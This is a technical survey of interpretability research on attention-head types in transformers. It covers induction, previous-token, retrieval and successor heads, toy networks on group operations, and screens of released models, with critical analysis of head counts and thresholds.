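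Networks of different depths can also represent the same function. A harder version of the task requires a match on the last $k$ tokens instead of only the last one. An earlier construction handled every $k$ with three layers of one head each, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough.

### Two ways to build an induction head

In the standard construction, a previous-token head writes "Harry" into the position of "Potter", where the induction head finds it through its keys. The alternative that Elhage and colleagues call pointer arithmetic uses positions as addresses. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares the two step by step.

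With pointer arithmetic, the first head is a duplicate-token head. At the second "Harry" it attends to the first "Harry", at position $j$, and copies that token's position vector $p_j$. The induction head builds its query from this vector, moves it one step forward, and attends to position $j+1$, where "Potter" is. If the duplicate-token head has the OV matrix $D$, the relevant part of the score for attending to position $s$ is

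$$p_j\, D\, W_{QK}\, p_s^{\top}$$

The shift by one is easy to implement if position vectors consist of pairs $(\cos \omega t, \sin \omega t)$ for several frequencies $\omega$. Moving from $t$ to $t+1$ rotates each pair by the angle $\omega$. If $D W_{QK}$ performs that rotation, the score becomes $\sum_\omega \cos(\omega(j+1-s))$, which is highest at $s = j+1$.

| | Key composition | Pointer arithmetic |
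|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | Previous-token head | Duplicate-token head |
| Where it writes | At "Potter" | At the second "Harry" |
| What it writes | The token "Harry" | The position of the first "Harry" |
| What the induction head looks for | A position preceded by the current token | The position after the stored one |
| Needs position vectors in the residual stream | No | Yes |

Removing the earlier head can help distinguish the key-composition and pointer-arithmetic versions, which prefix-matching and copying scores can't do. When Xu removed previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, induction disappeared, as key composition predicts. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, however, so the same experiment might disrupt induction less there. The tutorial *Induction heads—illustrated* suggests that the pointer version forms less easily, though it adds that much depends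 on the architecture.

The circuit can vary even within one model. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of a two-layer model. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads read from both the previous-token head and a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Other architectures require other designs. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) constructs induction in a transformer with no position encoding, which takes three layers because the first has to work out the positions. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using text on both sides. Suppose the second "Potter" in "Harry Potter ... Harry Potter" is hidden. The model can't form a query from the hidden token, so a first-layer head copies the preceding "Harry" into both the hidden position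 and the earlier "Potter". The induction head matches the two copies and attends to the earlier "Potter". These models also have a mirror-image version that matches on the following token. The copying is imperfect. Over the full vocabulary, one representative head made the copied token its top prediction for about one source token in five.

### What toy networks share

A construction shows only that a solution is possible, so researchers train toy networks to see which solution training selects. Chughtai and colleagues used tasks from group theory. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements $a$ and $b$ into an element $ab$ of the same set. One example is addition on a 12-hour clock, where $5 + 8 = 1$. Another is the 120 ways to shuffle five objects, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. The network receives $a$ and $b$ and must output $ab$.

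The algorithm they found has three steps:

1. Turn each element into a matrix, $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each candidate answer $c$, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. It is highest when $c = ab$.

For addition modulo $n$, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/n)$, where $k$ is a frequency. Several values of $k$ would work. More generally, each group has a finite list of basic matrix representations, and a network can use one or combine several.

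Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures, a feed-forward network and a transformer, on seven groups with four random seeds each. By their analysis, every network used the algorithm, but networks trained from different seeds differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. In 50 further runs on the shuffling group, most networks ended up with two representations and some with more, but none learned the six-dimensional one. The usual pair was a one-dimensional representation, which records only whether a shuffle is even or odd, and a four-dimensional one, which determines the shuffle completely.

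The researchers had expected the networks to favor simpler representations, but a representation's dimension only loosely predicted whether they learned it. The networks learned one four-dimensional representation more often than another that would have performed better with weights of the same size. Transformers also learned fewer representations than the feed-forward networks, despite having more parameters. The shared algorithm supports weak universality, while the variation between seeds is evidence against the strong form. Still, even when no particular component is guaranteed to appear, some are much more likely to appear than others.

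Later work challenged the claim that the networks share an algorithm. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found a different kind of circuit, built on cosets. Cosets are subsets of a group that resemble the sets of numbers with the same remainder.

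Addition produced a disagreement of its own. Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), found two mechanisms for it. Both place the inputs on a circle, with $E_a = [\cos(2\pi a/n), \sin(2\pi a/n)]$. The "clock" adds the two angles. The "pizza" averages the two points:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi(a-b)}{n}\Big)\Big[\cos\frac{\pi(a+b)}{n},\ \sin\frac{\pi(a+b)}{n}\Big]$$

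The line from the center through the midpoint still depends on $a+b$, so the network can recover the sum. The signal is weak, though, when the two inputs lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. McCracken and colleagues recount that training settings could determine which mechanism a network learned, and that some networks contained both.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency and is active only for a set of answers that are close together at that frequency. The correct answer is the one for which neurons of several frequencies are all active.

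Their theory also explains why networks trained from different seeds learn different frequencies. They prove that about $\log n$ randomly chosen frequencies are enough, with good probability, to separate the correct answer from all the others. Almost any set of that size works, so two networks need not learn the same one. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with $\log n$ in clocks, pizzas and feed-forward networks.

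The reply shows that networks can share a plan but carry it out differently. We can't predict from the shared plan which frequencies a particular network uses, or whether it adds angles or averages points. Induction is similar. Two models can both look up what followed the current token the last time it appeared, one using key composition and the other pointer arithmetic. Someone who needs to edit or remove the circuit will have to know which one the model uses.

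These toy networks also had a single task with an exact answer, whereas a language model has to use a limited set of heads for many tasks. Chughtai and colleagues did not test whether their conclusions extend to larger models on practical tasks.

### Several explanations of one network

Comparing circuits across models assumes that each model has one correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) tested this assumption on networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same network's behavior, and more than one interpretation for a single circuit. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, they found that several algorithms could pass the causal tests for one network, and that one algorithm could match different parts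 of the network's internal activity.

This makes comparisons of circuits risky. If two teams report different circuits for the same task in two models, the models may differ, or the teams may have chosen different explanations that each fit both models. A match is also doubtful if the second team searched only for the circuit the first had published. But the networks in this experiment were tiny, and stricter or additional criteria might rule out some of the alternative explanations.

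The problem affects head types less when they are defined by a measurement. A head's prefix-matching score on a fixed set of texts is the same however a researcher interprets the circuit around it. The problem arises with claims about which heads work together and what each contributes.

### What to expect in real models

If this reasoning is right, previous-token and induction heads should appear in almost every transformer that has at least two layers and was trained on ordinary text. A capable model without them would be strong evidence against this reasoning. The prediction covers only networks with attention, since other architectures may copy by other means. First-token heads should also be common, but because of the softmax rather than the usefulness of copying.

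The case for the other types is weaker. Ordered series such as the days of the week are a narrower pattern than repetition, so a successor head can lower the loss in fewer places. A copy-suppression head is useful only if earlier components predict repeated tokens too strongly, and whether they do may vary from model to model.

The same type of head can appear at different indices in different models. The number of heads of each type can also differ, because several weak induction heads can raise a logit as much as one strong head. Retraining with a new seed should therefore change which heads do induction, and perhaps how many, far more often than it changes whether any do.

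## Screening released models: induction and previous-token heads

Screening trained models is the direct way to check whether previous-token and induction heads are as common as the theory predicts. Researchers run every head on test sequences and count the ones that match the pattern. They have found induction heads in models from several developers, ranging from 13 million to 20 billion parameters. It is much less settled how many heads of each type a model has and how alike those heads are.

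### Olsson and colleagues' 34 models

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic conducted the first broad survey, following 34 transformers through training. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, half of them without feed-forward networks. Six were full-scale models, ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. The others were variants, such as copies of the small models trained only on internet books.

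At every saved snapshot they gave each head a prefix-matching score. They also measured how much the model gained from a longer context, using the difference in loss between a late token and an early one:

$$\text{in-context learning score} = \mathcal{L}_{500} - \mathcal{L}_{50}$$

A more negative score means the context helps more. Early in training, the score's magnitude was under 0.15 nats (units of loss measured with natural logarithms). Then, in a narrow window somewhere between 1 and 5 billion tokens, it grew to about 0.4 nats and some heads' prefix-matching scores rose abruptly. Both changes occurred in every model with more than one layer. The one-layer models never developed induction heads, except for the smeared-key variant.

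The survey covers a thousandfold range of model sizes and contains no counterexample. It provides weaker evidence about the role of chance, because Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, and all models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order. The variants trained on books went through the same abrupt change, so the particular mixture of text was not responsible for it.

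The evidence that induction heads matter is weaker for the larger models, mostly for practical reasons. The small models had 200 snapshots each, while the full-scale models had only 14 or 15, spaced at doubling intervals. With so few snapshots, two curves that appear to rise together may have risen at somewhat different times. Ablation was also run only on the small models because it took too much compute at full scale.

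The abrupt change might be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. Other mechanisms that need such combinations could then form during the same period of training. A large model has more heads available for these mechanisms, so induction heads might account for a smaller share of its improvement, even though the curves look the same. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative to their own account.

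The scores separated induction heads from other heads less sharply in the large models. Full-scale models with more than 16 layers also contained a few heads that attended to the right token but then lowered its logit. These "anti-copying" heads look similar to copy-suppression heads, though the survey did not establish what they do.

In his comment on the paper, Tom Lieberum applied the same criteria to publicly available models. He found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, an early open model family from EleutherAI. In GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2, head L21H20 attended from almost every token of a repeated paragraph to the token that had followed it the first time. Head L12H0 of GPT-Neo-2.7B did the same, but these are individual examples rather than counts.

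### How many heads of each type

Xu provides counts for more recent models. Comparable induction counts start with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model, because Xu tested the 51-million-parameter model only on recalling codewords.

| Model | Heads in total | Induction, 50× or more | Previous-token, 50× or more | Previous-token, 100× or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 144 | 5 or 6 | not given | not given |
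| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | not given | not given |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

Both types appear in all three larger models, which differ in training data and codebase and include one mixture of experts. (For the 124M model, the paper reports five induction heads in one place and six in another.) Induction heads make up between 1% and 4% of all heads. Previous-token heads are two to four times as common, and the table probably undercounts them, because Xu counts a head only if previous-token attention is the pattern it matches best.

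Xu concludes that the number of induction heads grows more slowly than the total number of heads. This holds across all five models together, but not between the two Pythia models. Pythia 1B has more parameters than Pythia 410M but only a third as many heads, and it has 3 induction heads to the smaller model's 11, which is close to proportional. The slower growth comes from comparing models that also differ in family and training data, and either difference could be responsible.

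For three smaller models, Xu also sorted the heads with the highest participation-ratio ranking by their best-matching pattern.

| Best-matching pattern | GPT-2-style 124M, top 30 | Pythia 160M, top 30 | Pythia 410M, top 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 9 | 9 | 25 |
| Current position (self) | 14 | 11 | 18 |
| Induction | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| First token | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| None | 2 | 2 | 15 |

The full screen of Pythia 410M found 11 induction heads, so the induction row doesn't mean that induction fades as models grow. Most of the heads missing from that row rank too low to enter the table or match another pattern better.

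In each of these three models, Xu found one previous-token head with extreme selectivity, ranging from 23,634 in Pythia 410M to 81,792 in Pythia 160M. Xu calls this a real architectural regularity and suggests that each model compresses the function into a single near-perfect head.

The pattern is less consistent in the larger models. Pythia 1B has two very sharp previous-token heads, both with selectivities above a million. OLMo has one clear leader, with a selectivity of 10,477 compared with 654 for the next head. The top three heads in OLMoE have selectivities of 5,178, 2,369 and 2,088. If the baseline covers all the other positions, these heads put roughly 95%, 90% and 89% of their attention on the previous token. All six models have at least one very sharp previous-token head, and four have exactly one.

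### Is a fixed share of heads specialized?

The boldest claim in Xu's paper is that 17–19% of a model's heads do identifiable specialized work, whatever the size of the model. If true, a nearly constant proportion of specialized heads would be a much stronger regularity than the existence of a head type.

The figures are 28 of 144 heads in the 124M model (19.4%), 27 of 144 in Pythia 160M (18.8%) and 65 of 384 in Pythia 410M (16.9%). The largest of these three models is 3.3 times the size of the smallest, although Xu describes the range as eightfold. For each Pythia model, the counts by pattern differ by one head from the total used to calculate the percentage.

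The larger problem is how the percentage arises. Xu classified only the top 30 heads in the two smaller models and the top 80 in the third, and both cut-offs are 20.8% of the total. The result could not have exceeded that number. Since between 81% and 93% of the heads above the cut-off matched some pattern, the fraction had to land at about 17–19%:

$$\frac{\text{classified}}{\text{all heads}} = \frac{k}{\text{all heads}} \times \frac{\text{classified}}{k} \approx 0.208 \times (0.81 \text{ to } 0.93)$$

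In Xu's ranking of the heads, the scores bend at a similar place in each model, after 16% to 21% of the heads, so the cut-off is not arbitrary. But the bend doesn't show that the heads below it lack a recognizable function. In Pythia 410M, at least 70% of all heads qualify as first-token heads under the same threshold, and first-token heads count toward the 16.9%. Excluding them, because they usually write very little, gives about 19%, 15% and 11% for the three models, so the share then falls as the models grow.

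Xu also counted the heads above the statistical floor for induction selectivity, a check that did not depend on the ranking. These heads made up 18.1% of the total in Pythia 160M and 18.5% in Pythia 410M, which Xu presents as independent confirmation. At the billion-parameter scale, the share was 25.8% in Pythia 1B, 4.7% in OLMo 1B and 27.3% in OLMoE.

Those three numbers rule out a universal constant, and Xu describes the regularity only as one within a model family. Even that is too broad, because Pythia 1B belongs to the same family as the two models that agree but does not match them. It is also unclear why the two methods should agree, and they could both arrive at 18% by coincidence because they count different things. One counts heads that match any of six patterns, and the other counts heads with slightly more induction-like attention than chance. In Pythia 160M, the second method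 picks out about 26 heads, although the first labeled only two as induction heads.

### Induction without counting heads

A screen that relies on thresholds could miss induction if a model spreads it over many heads that each score below the threshold. *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (Luick, 2024) avoided this problem by measuring the residual stream, rather than individual heads, in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL.

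The test text is a block of 64 random tokens written twice. Luick shrinks the input vector of one token slightly, by 5% in a typical run, and records how much the vectors at later positions change. Let $x_j$ be the vector at position $j$ at some depth in the model, and $\tilde{x}_{i,j}$ the same vector after a change to token $i$. In a text of $T$ tokens, the average response at distance $d$ is

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{T-d}\sum_i \big\lVert \tilde{x}_{i,\,i+d} - x_{i+d} \big\rVert$$

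Suppose the random block contains "Harry Potter". A model that does induction uses the first "Potter" when it processes the second "Harry", 63 positions later. Changing a token should therefore have an unusually large effect 63 positions later. In a model that only links copies of the same token, the effect would peak at 64 positions.

In early layers the response peaks at 64, but by the last layer it peaks at 63 in all three models. The peak shifts smoothly in GPT-2-XL, while in Llama-3.2-3B it jumps back and forth several times before settling. For small changes, the response is proportional to the size of the change, so the result does not depend on the choice of 5%.

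This is good evidence that three quite different models perform induction on random tokens, but it can't show how many heads are responsible. In Gemma-2-2B, attention and feed-forward layers contributed about equally to the signal, so a complete list of induction heads would still leave out part of what produces it.

### Induction heads that choose differently

The standard test repeats a random block once, so each token has only one earlier successor. Real text is rarely so simple. For example, "the" may have preceded 50 different nouns. The test doesn't show how a head handles several candidates, and heads differ in this even within one model.

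Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, examined a group of induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and looked at which repetition each head used.

| Head | Where it attends when a phrase occurs seven times |
|---|---|
| L15H1 | Mostly the latest repetition |
| L15H4 | All earlier repetitions about equally |
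| L15H6 | Mostly the first occurrence |
| L15H7 | All earlier repetitions, including the words around the successor |

They then scrambled the words of the third repetition, which made it useless for prediction, and L15H4 and L15H7 almost stopped attending to it. Next, they mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, using each three times. L15H7 attended to all versions alike at first, but after three repetitions it attended mainly to earlier copies of the current version. The demonstration covers only one phrase and one layer, and the heads were candidates partly because they resembled L15H4. Still, four heads that would share a label in any of the counts above follow at least three different rules.

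The follow-up, *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025), tested more models with a more systematic design. It fixed several orderings of a few random tokens and strung the orderings together at random. With the orderings "b c a" and "c b a", for instance, "c" is followed by "a" in the first and "b" in the second, so a head that matches only the current token can't reliably predict the next one. In a harder version, the orderings themselves occurred in fixed larger sequences.

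Saanum and colleagues picked out induction heads in three Qwen2.5 models (0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters) with the usual repeated-token test. They then measured how often each head attended to a successor from the right kind of context. All three models had some "adaptive" heads, which improved as the sequence went on, and some "static" heads, which did not. They report the same results for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) and Qwen3-0.6B.

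The distinction between adaptive and static heads also appears in ordinary language. One prompt mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then mentions the Alamo again and ends in "San". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adaptive head L19H3 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while the static head L2H3 attended to both about equally.

Saanum and colleagues conclude that a previous-token head in the same model, L13H4, also passes along information about a longer stretch of text. Its attention pattern is that of a plain previous-token head, but a linear classifier could tell from its output, with over 90% accuracy, whether the current ordering matched the one before it. When they removed the head, an induction head in the next layer still attended to successors but almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right context. Another previous-token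 head may have continued to support the basic matching, which would explain why only the ability to distinguish contexts was lost.

Induction heads in large models differ in what they match as well as in which successor they attend to. Olsson and colleagues picked out three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that all attended correctly on random repeated tokens. One copies text literally. Another attends across English, French and German versions of a sentence to the word that comes next in meaning. On lines such as "March fish: 0", where the number stands for the combination of a month and an animal, the third puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. Their prefix-matching scores are 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94, respectively. The translating head's copying score is only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the literal one, probably because later layers still have to process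 its output.

### From presence to dependence

Screening shows that a head can follow a pattern on the test sequences, but not that the model needs the head. Some screens of released models therefore include a first check of whether it does. When Saanum and colleagues removed all the induction heads they had found, the two smaller Qwen2.5 models fell to chance on the artificial sequences and the 3B model lost much of its accuracy. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports a similar experiment on two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing even a small share of the induction heads lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, bringing the models close to chance.

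These tasks consist of repeated patterns, so induction heads should matter most for them. The heads may matter less for learning a new task from a few examples than their prevalence suggests. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) contrasts them with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. The paper speculates that induction helps a model acquire this more complex mechanism, which then accounts for most of the few-shot learning. If so, a screen of a finished model would still find the induction heads, even though part of their importance was during training.

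## Screening released models: successor, copy-suppression, retrieval and other heads

Researchers have tested few head types as widely as induction heads. Retrieval heads come closest, with tests in at least five model families, followed by successor heads. Most of the detailed evidence for copy suppression comes from one head in GPT-2 small.

### Retrieval heads

A retrieval head finds a requested piece of information in a long text and copies it into the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a short "needle", such as the advice to eat a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park, in a long, unrelated document and asked the model about it.

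While the model writes its answer, a head copies a token if the position it attends to most lies in the needle and holds the very token that the model is producing. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with documents of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted every head with an average above 0.1 as a retrieval head. They screened 11 models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, from 6 to 34 billion parameters, including one mixture-of-experts model. In each model, about 3% to 6% of the heads qualified as retrieval heads, while 45% to 73% never copied a needle token.

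Several of those 11 models are chat or long-context versions of another model on the list, so only about six seem to be independently trained. The scores of these versions correlate with those of their base model at more than 0.8. Between families the correlation is below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different training recipes. But head numbers are arbitrary, so a head-by-head correlation would be low even between two models with the same number of retrieval heads in each layer.

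The models depend on these heads. When Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50. Disabling random heads did much less damage. With only the strongest heads disabled, a model might recall the sandwich but not the park. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, disabling retrieval heads also lowered accuracy on questions about recent news articles and on problems the model reasoned through in writing, but made little difference when the model answered directly from memory.

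It is less clear that retrieval heads are a separate type. Suppose the model is copying "Dolores Park" from its context and has just written "Dolores". An induction head attends to "Park", the token after the earlier "Dolores", and promotes it, which is what the retrieval score counts. Only the start of the answer requires a head that uses the question to find the right place in the context. Wu and colleagues based their idea partly on induction heads and acknowledge the similarity, so some of the heads they counted may be induction heads.

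Newer models have retrieval heads too. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that they make up 4.1% of attention heads in Llama-2, 4.6% in Llama-3.1, 7.5% in Qwen and 8.5% in OLMo. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) finds relatively few strong ones in two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) looks for a related type, retrieval-transition heads, in Qwen2.5-32B and a 42-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the Phi-3.5 family. Its maps show only the 50 highest-scoring heads in each model, so the total number of such heads can't be read from them.

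In Llama-3.1 and Qwen, which use grouped-query attention, *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* describes retrieval heads as spread across the groups instead of clustered within them. Groups with at least one retrieval head contain 2.1 on average in Qwen, where a group has seven heads, and 1.5 in Llama-3.1, where it has four. But if a share $p$ of all heads landed at random in groups of size $g$, the expected number would be

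$$\frac{gp}{1-(1-p)^g}$$

or about 1.25 for Qwen and 1.07 for Llama-3.1. Retrieval heads therefore cluster more than chance predicts, although few groups consist of them entirely. Part of this may simply reflect their concentration in certain layers.

The same paper also gives a reason to doubt that retrieval heads work alike in every model. It measures "dimension utility", or how much a head uses its internal dimensions. Retrieval heads score lower than other heads in Qwen and higher in OLMo, with no significant difference in the two Llama models.

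Later work has changed the definition as well. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) objects that the original score misses heads that find relevant passages without copying them word for word. Its alternative, as *DySCO* (2026) states it, adds up the attention that runs from the question $q$ to the relevant document $d^*$:

$$\text{QRScore}(h) = \sum_{i\in q}\ \sum_{j\in d^*} a^{(h)}_{ij}$$

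Researchers then typically keep the top 1% to 2% of heads, which is a practical way to choose heads for a search tool but makes them equally rare in every model by construction. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) uses the name for yet another kind of head, one whose ten most strongly promoted tokens include the correct answer on at least 10% of prompts, so counts from these papers aren't comparable.

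Even under a single definition, which heads qualify depends on the text. Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in a long-context Llama-2-7B and 36 in a long-context Yi-6B that copied something in every test, while weaker heads did so only for some needles. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the active heads change even from one generated token to the next. Ablating the heads active at a given step severely reduced performance, and heads from a fixed list could not replace them.

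### Successor heads

Gould and colleagues find successor heads from their weights, so no needle or prompt is involved. Their dataset covers eight series:

- the numbers 1 to 200;
- the words "one" to "twenty" and "first" to "tenth";
- the days and the months, each in full and abbreviated;
- the letters of the alphabet.

For each token $t$ they check whether the next item in its series has a higher value in the head's output matrix $M_h^{\text{succ}}$ than any other item. Writing $D$ for the dataset and $T(t)$ for the series that contains $t$, the succession score is

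$$S_h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t\in D}\mathbb{1}\Big[\text{next}(t) = \arg\max_{u\in T(t)} M_h^{\text{succ}}(t,u)\Big]$$

Gould and colleagues counted a head as a successor head if its score was above one half, and they found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

The threshold is more lenient than it looks. Numbers make up 200 of the 294 listed items, so a head that only increments numbers could pass. "Tuesday" is also compared only with the other six days, not with the rest of the vocabulary. Still, no head in GPT-2 Large passes. Successor heads are common, but a capable model can lack one, or at least lack one strong enough to pass this test.

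Where the type exists, one head can score far above the rest. In Pythia-1.4B, head L12H0 scores eight times as high as the next-highest head. The dataset did not include Roman numerals. All the Pythia models tested, each with at least a billion parameters, did well on them, but the original Llama-7B did not.

Gould and colleagues also studied what information the head uses. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the first feed-forward network's outputs for number tokens in Pythia-1.4B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a larger set. For each number, they removed one feature at a time and recorded which removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit tended to depend on the same feature. In a typical group, such as 3, 13, 23 and so on, about 58% of the numbers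 had the same most important feature.

Other methods also recovered ten of these "mod-10" features, one per digit. A linear classifier trained to predict a number's last digit from its token vector learned similar directions. It also gave the correct position for 94 of 102 words such as "March" and "fourth". Individual neurons also fired at intervals of ten.

The features can be used to edit the head's output. For example, subtracting the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 makes the head promote "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months, but they did not work for days or letters. They worked poorly when the new digit was smaller, because the head is biased toward larger numbers, and the ten features don't explain this bias.

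In principle, shared features are stronger evidence of universality than shared behavior, because two heads can both turn 12 into 13 while reading quite different information. The standard in *Zoom In* requires both the same feature and the same construction. But the evidence for shared features covers fewer models than the evidence for successor heads. Gould and colleagues conclude that successor heads use similar mod-10 features in all cases, but the autoencoder results they present for other models cover only Pythia-2.8B and one variant of GPT-2 medium, not Llama-2.

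The model also computes the mod-10 features before the successor head. Encoding the last digit is useful to any model that reads decimal numbers, whether or not it has a successor head. The presence of these features in two models might therefore be due more to how people write numbers than to the heads. Searching for them in GPT-2 Large, which lacks a successor head by this test, would help separate the two explanations.

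On ordinary text, the successor head L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B does more than succession. Gould and colleagues ran the model on 128 passages from its training data and looked for positions where L12H0 lowered the loss. Succession accounted for 38% of the reduction. The head also completed acronyms, predicting "AP" after "access points (", and promoted numbers larger than one already mentioned. Some of the reduction came from plain copying, and 29% fit none of their categories. In all 64 numbered-list examples, L12H0 contributed more to the correct next item than any other head. These results cover one head in one model, so it is unknown whether successor heads in other models also complete acronyms.

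### Scoring many operations from the weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended this approach to 20 operations, such as turning a country into its capital. For each operation $R$ they collected a set $D_R$ of word pairs $(s,t)$, such as France and Paris, and measured how often the head promotes the second word when it attends to the first:

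$$\phi_R(h) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbb{1}\big[t \text{ is among the } n \text{ tokens that } h \text{ promotes most from } s\big]$$

They usually set $n$ to 10, but used 25 for Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary, and 1 and 3 for copying. A head counts as implementing the operation if it succeeds on at least 15% of the pairs. That threshold is low, but each success is hard to achieve, since "Paris" has to outrank nearly every token in the vocabulary. Random matrices almost never pass. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices and 250 of the 1,200 trained heads passed, and no random matrix passed in the other five models.

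The survey covers six models from four families. The table gives the number of heads for selected operations. The last row counts heads that lower the logit of the token they attend to. Elhelo and Geva did not score years in Llama-3.1.

| Operation | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B | Phi-2 | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 35 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 11 | 9 |
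| Copy a name | 71 | 3 | 14 | 25 | 27 | 23 |
| Country to capital | 60 | 5 | 26 | 17 | 26 | 31 |
| Adjective to comparative | 45 | 8 | 25 | 47 | 27 | 28 |
| Word to first letter | 4 | 15 | 19 | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| Year to next year | 47 | – | – | 16 | 14 | 22 |
| Word to homophone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppress a word | 8 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Most operations that are common in one model appear in all of them, and rare operations are rare in every model. The row for years independently supports the work on successor heads and adds a fourth model family, Phi-2. However, the share of heads that perform a given operation varies widely between models. About 5% of the heads in GPT-2 XL map countries to capitals, compared with 0.5% in Llama-3.1 70B.

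Elhelo and Geva base their case for universality on the best head in each model. The scores of these heads are only roughly similar across models, although Elhelo and Geva describe them as similar. The best country-to-capital head succeeds on 97% of the pairs in Pythia 12B and 87% in Llama-3.1 70B, but on 49% in Llama-3.1 8B, even though the cut-off for Llama is more generous. They also find that an operation is usually spread over many heads of varying strength.

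The scores reflect what the models use. Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads for an operation and tested the model on questions that require that operation. In Pythia 12B, accuracy on next-year questions fell from 92% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 87%. Accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to zero, and accuracy on other tasks barely fell. The drops in Llama-3.1 were often smaller, but for 9 of 11 operations they exceeded both the drop from removing random heads and the drop on other tasks.

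Low counts are harder to interpret. The survey finds only two general copying heads in Llama-3.1 8B, yet *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* identified seven induction heads in the instruction-tuned version by running it on text. As with other weight-based scores, raw token vectors may poorly approximate the input that a head in a deep layer receives. The method is also limited to operations that can be expressed as pairs of single tokens.

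Heads in smaller models tend to perform more unrelated operations. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the classified heads handle more than one category of operation (knowledge, grammar, translation or simple algorithms), compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. In the Llama-3.1 models, heads that share keys and values often implement the same operation. This agrees with the partial clustering of retrieval heads, which researchers found by a different method.

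A predefined list only covers types that someone has already thought of. Elhelo and Geva therefore also gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, the strongest token pairs of each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B and asked it to name a pattern. It found one for 62% of the heads, including some that map a period of time to a longer one, such as day to month and month to year. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o on whether a pattern was present. It is still unknown whether the newly described operations recur in other models.

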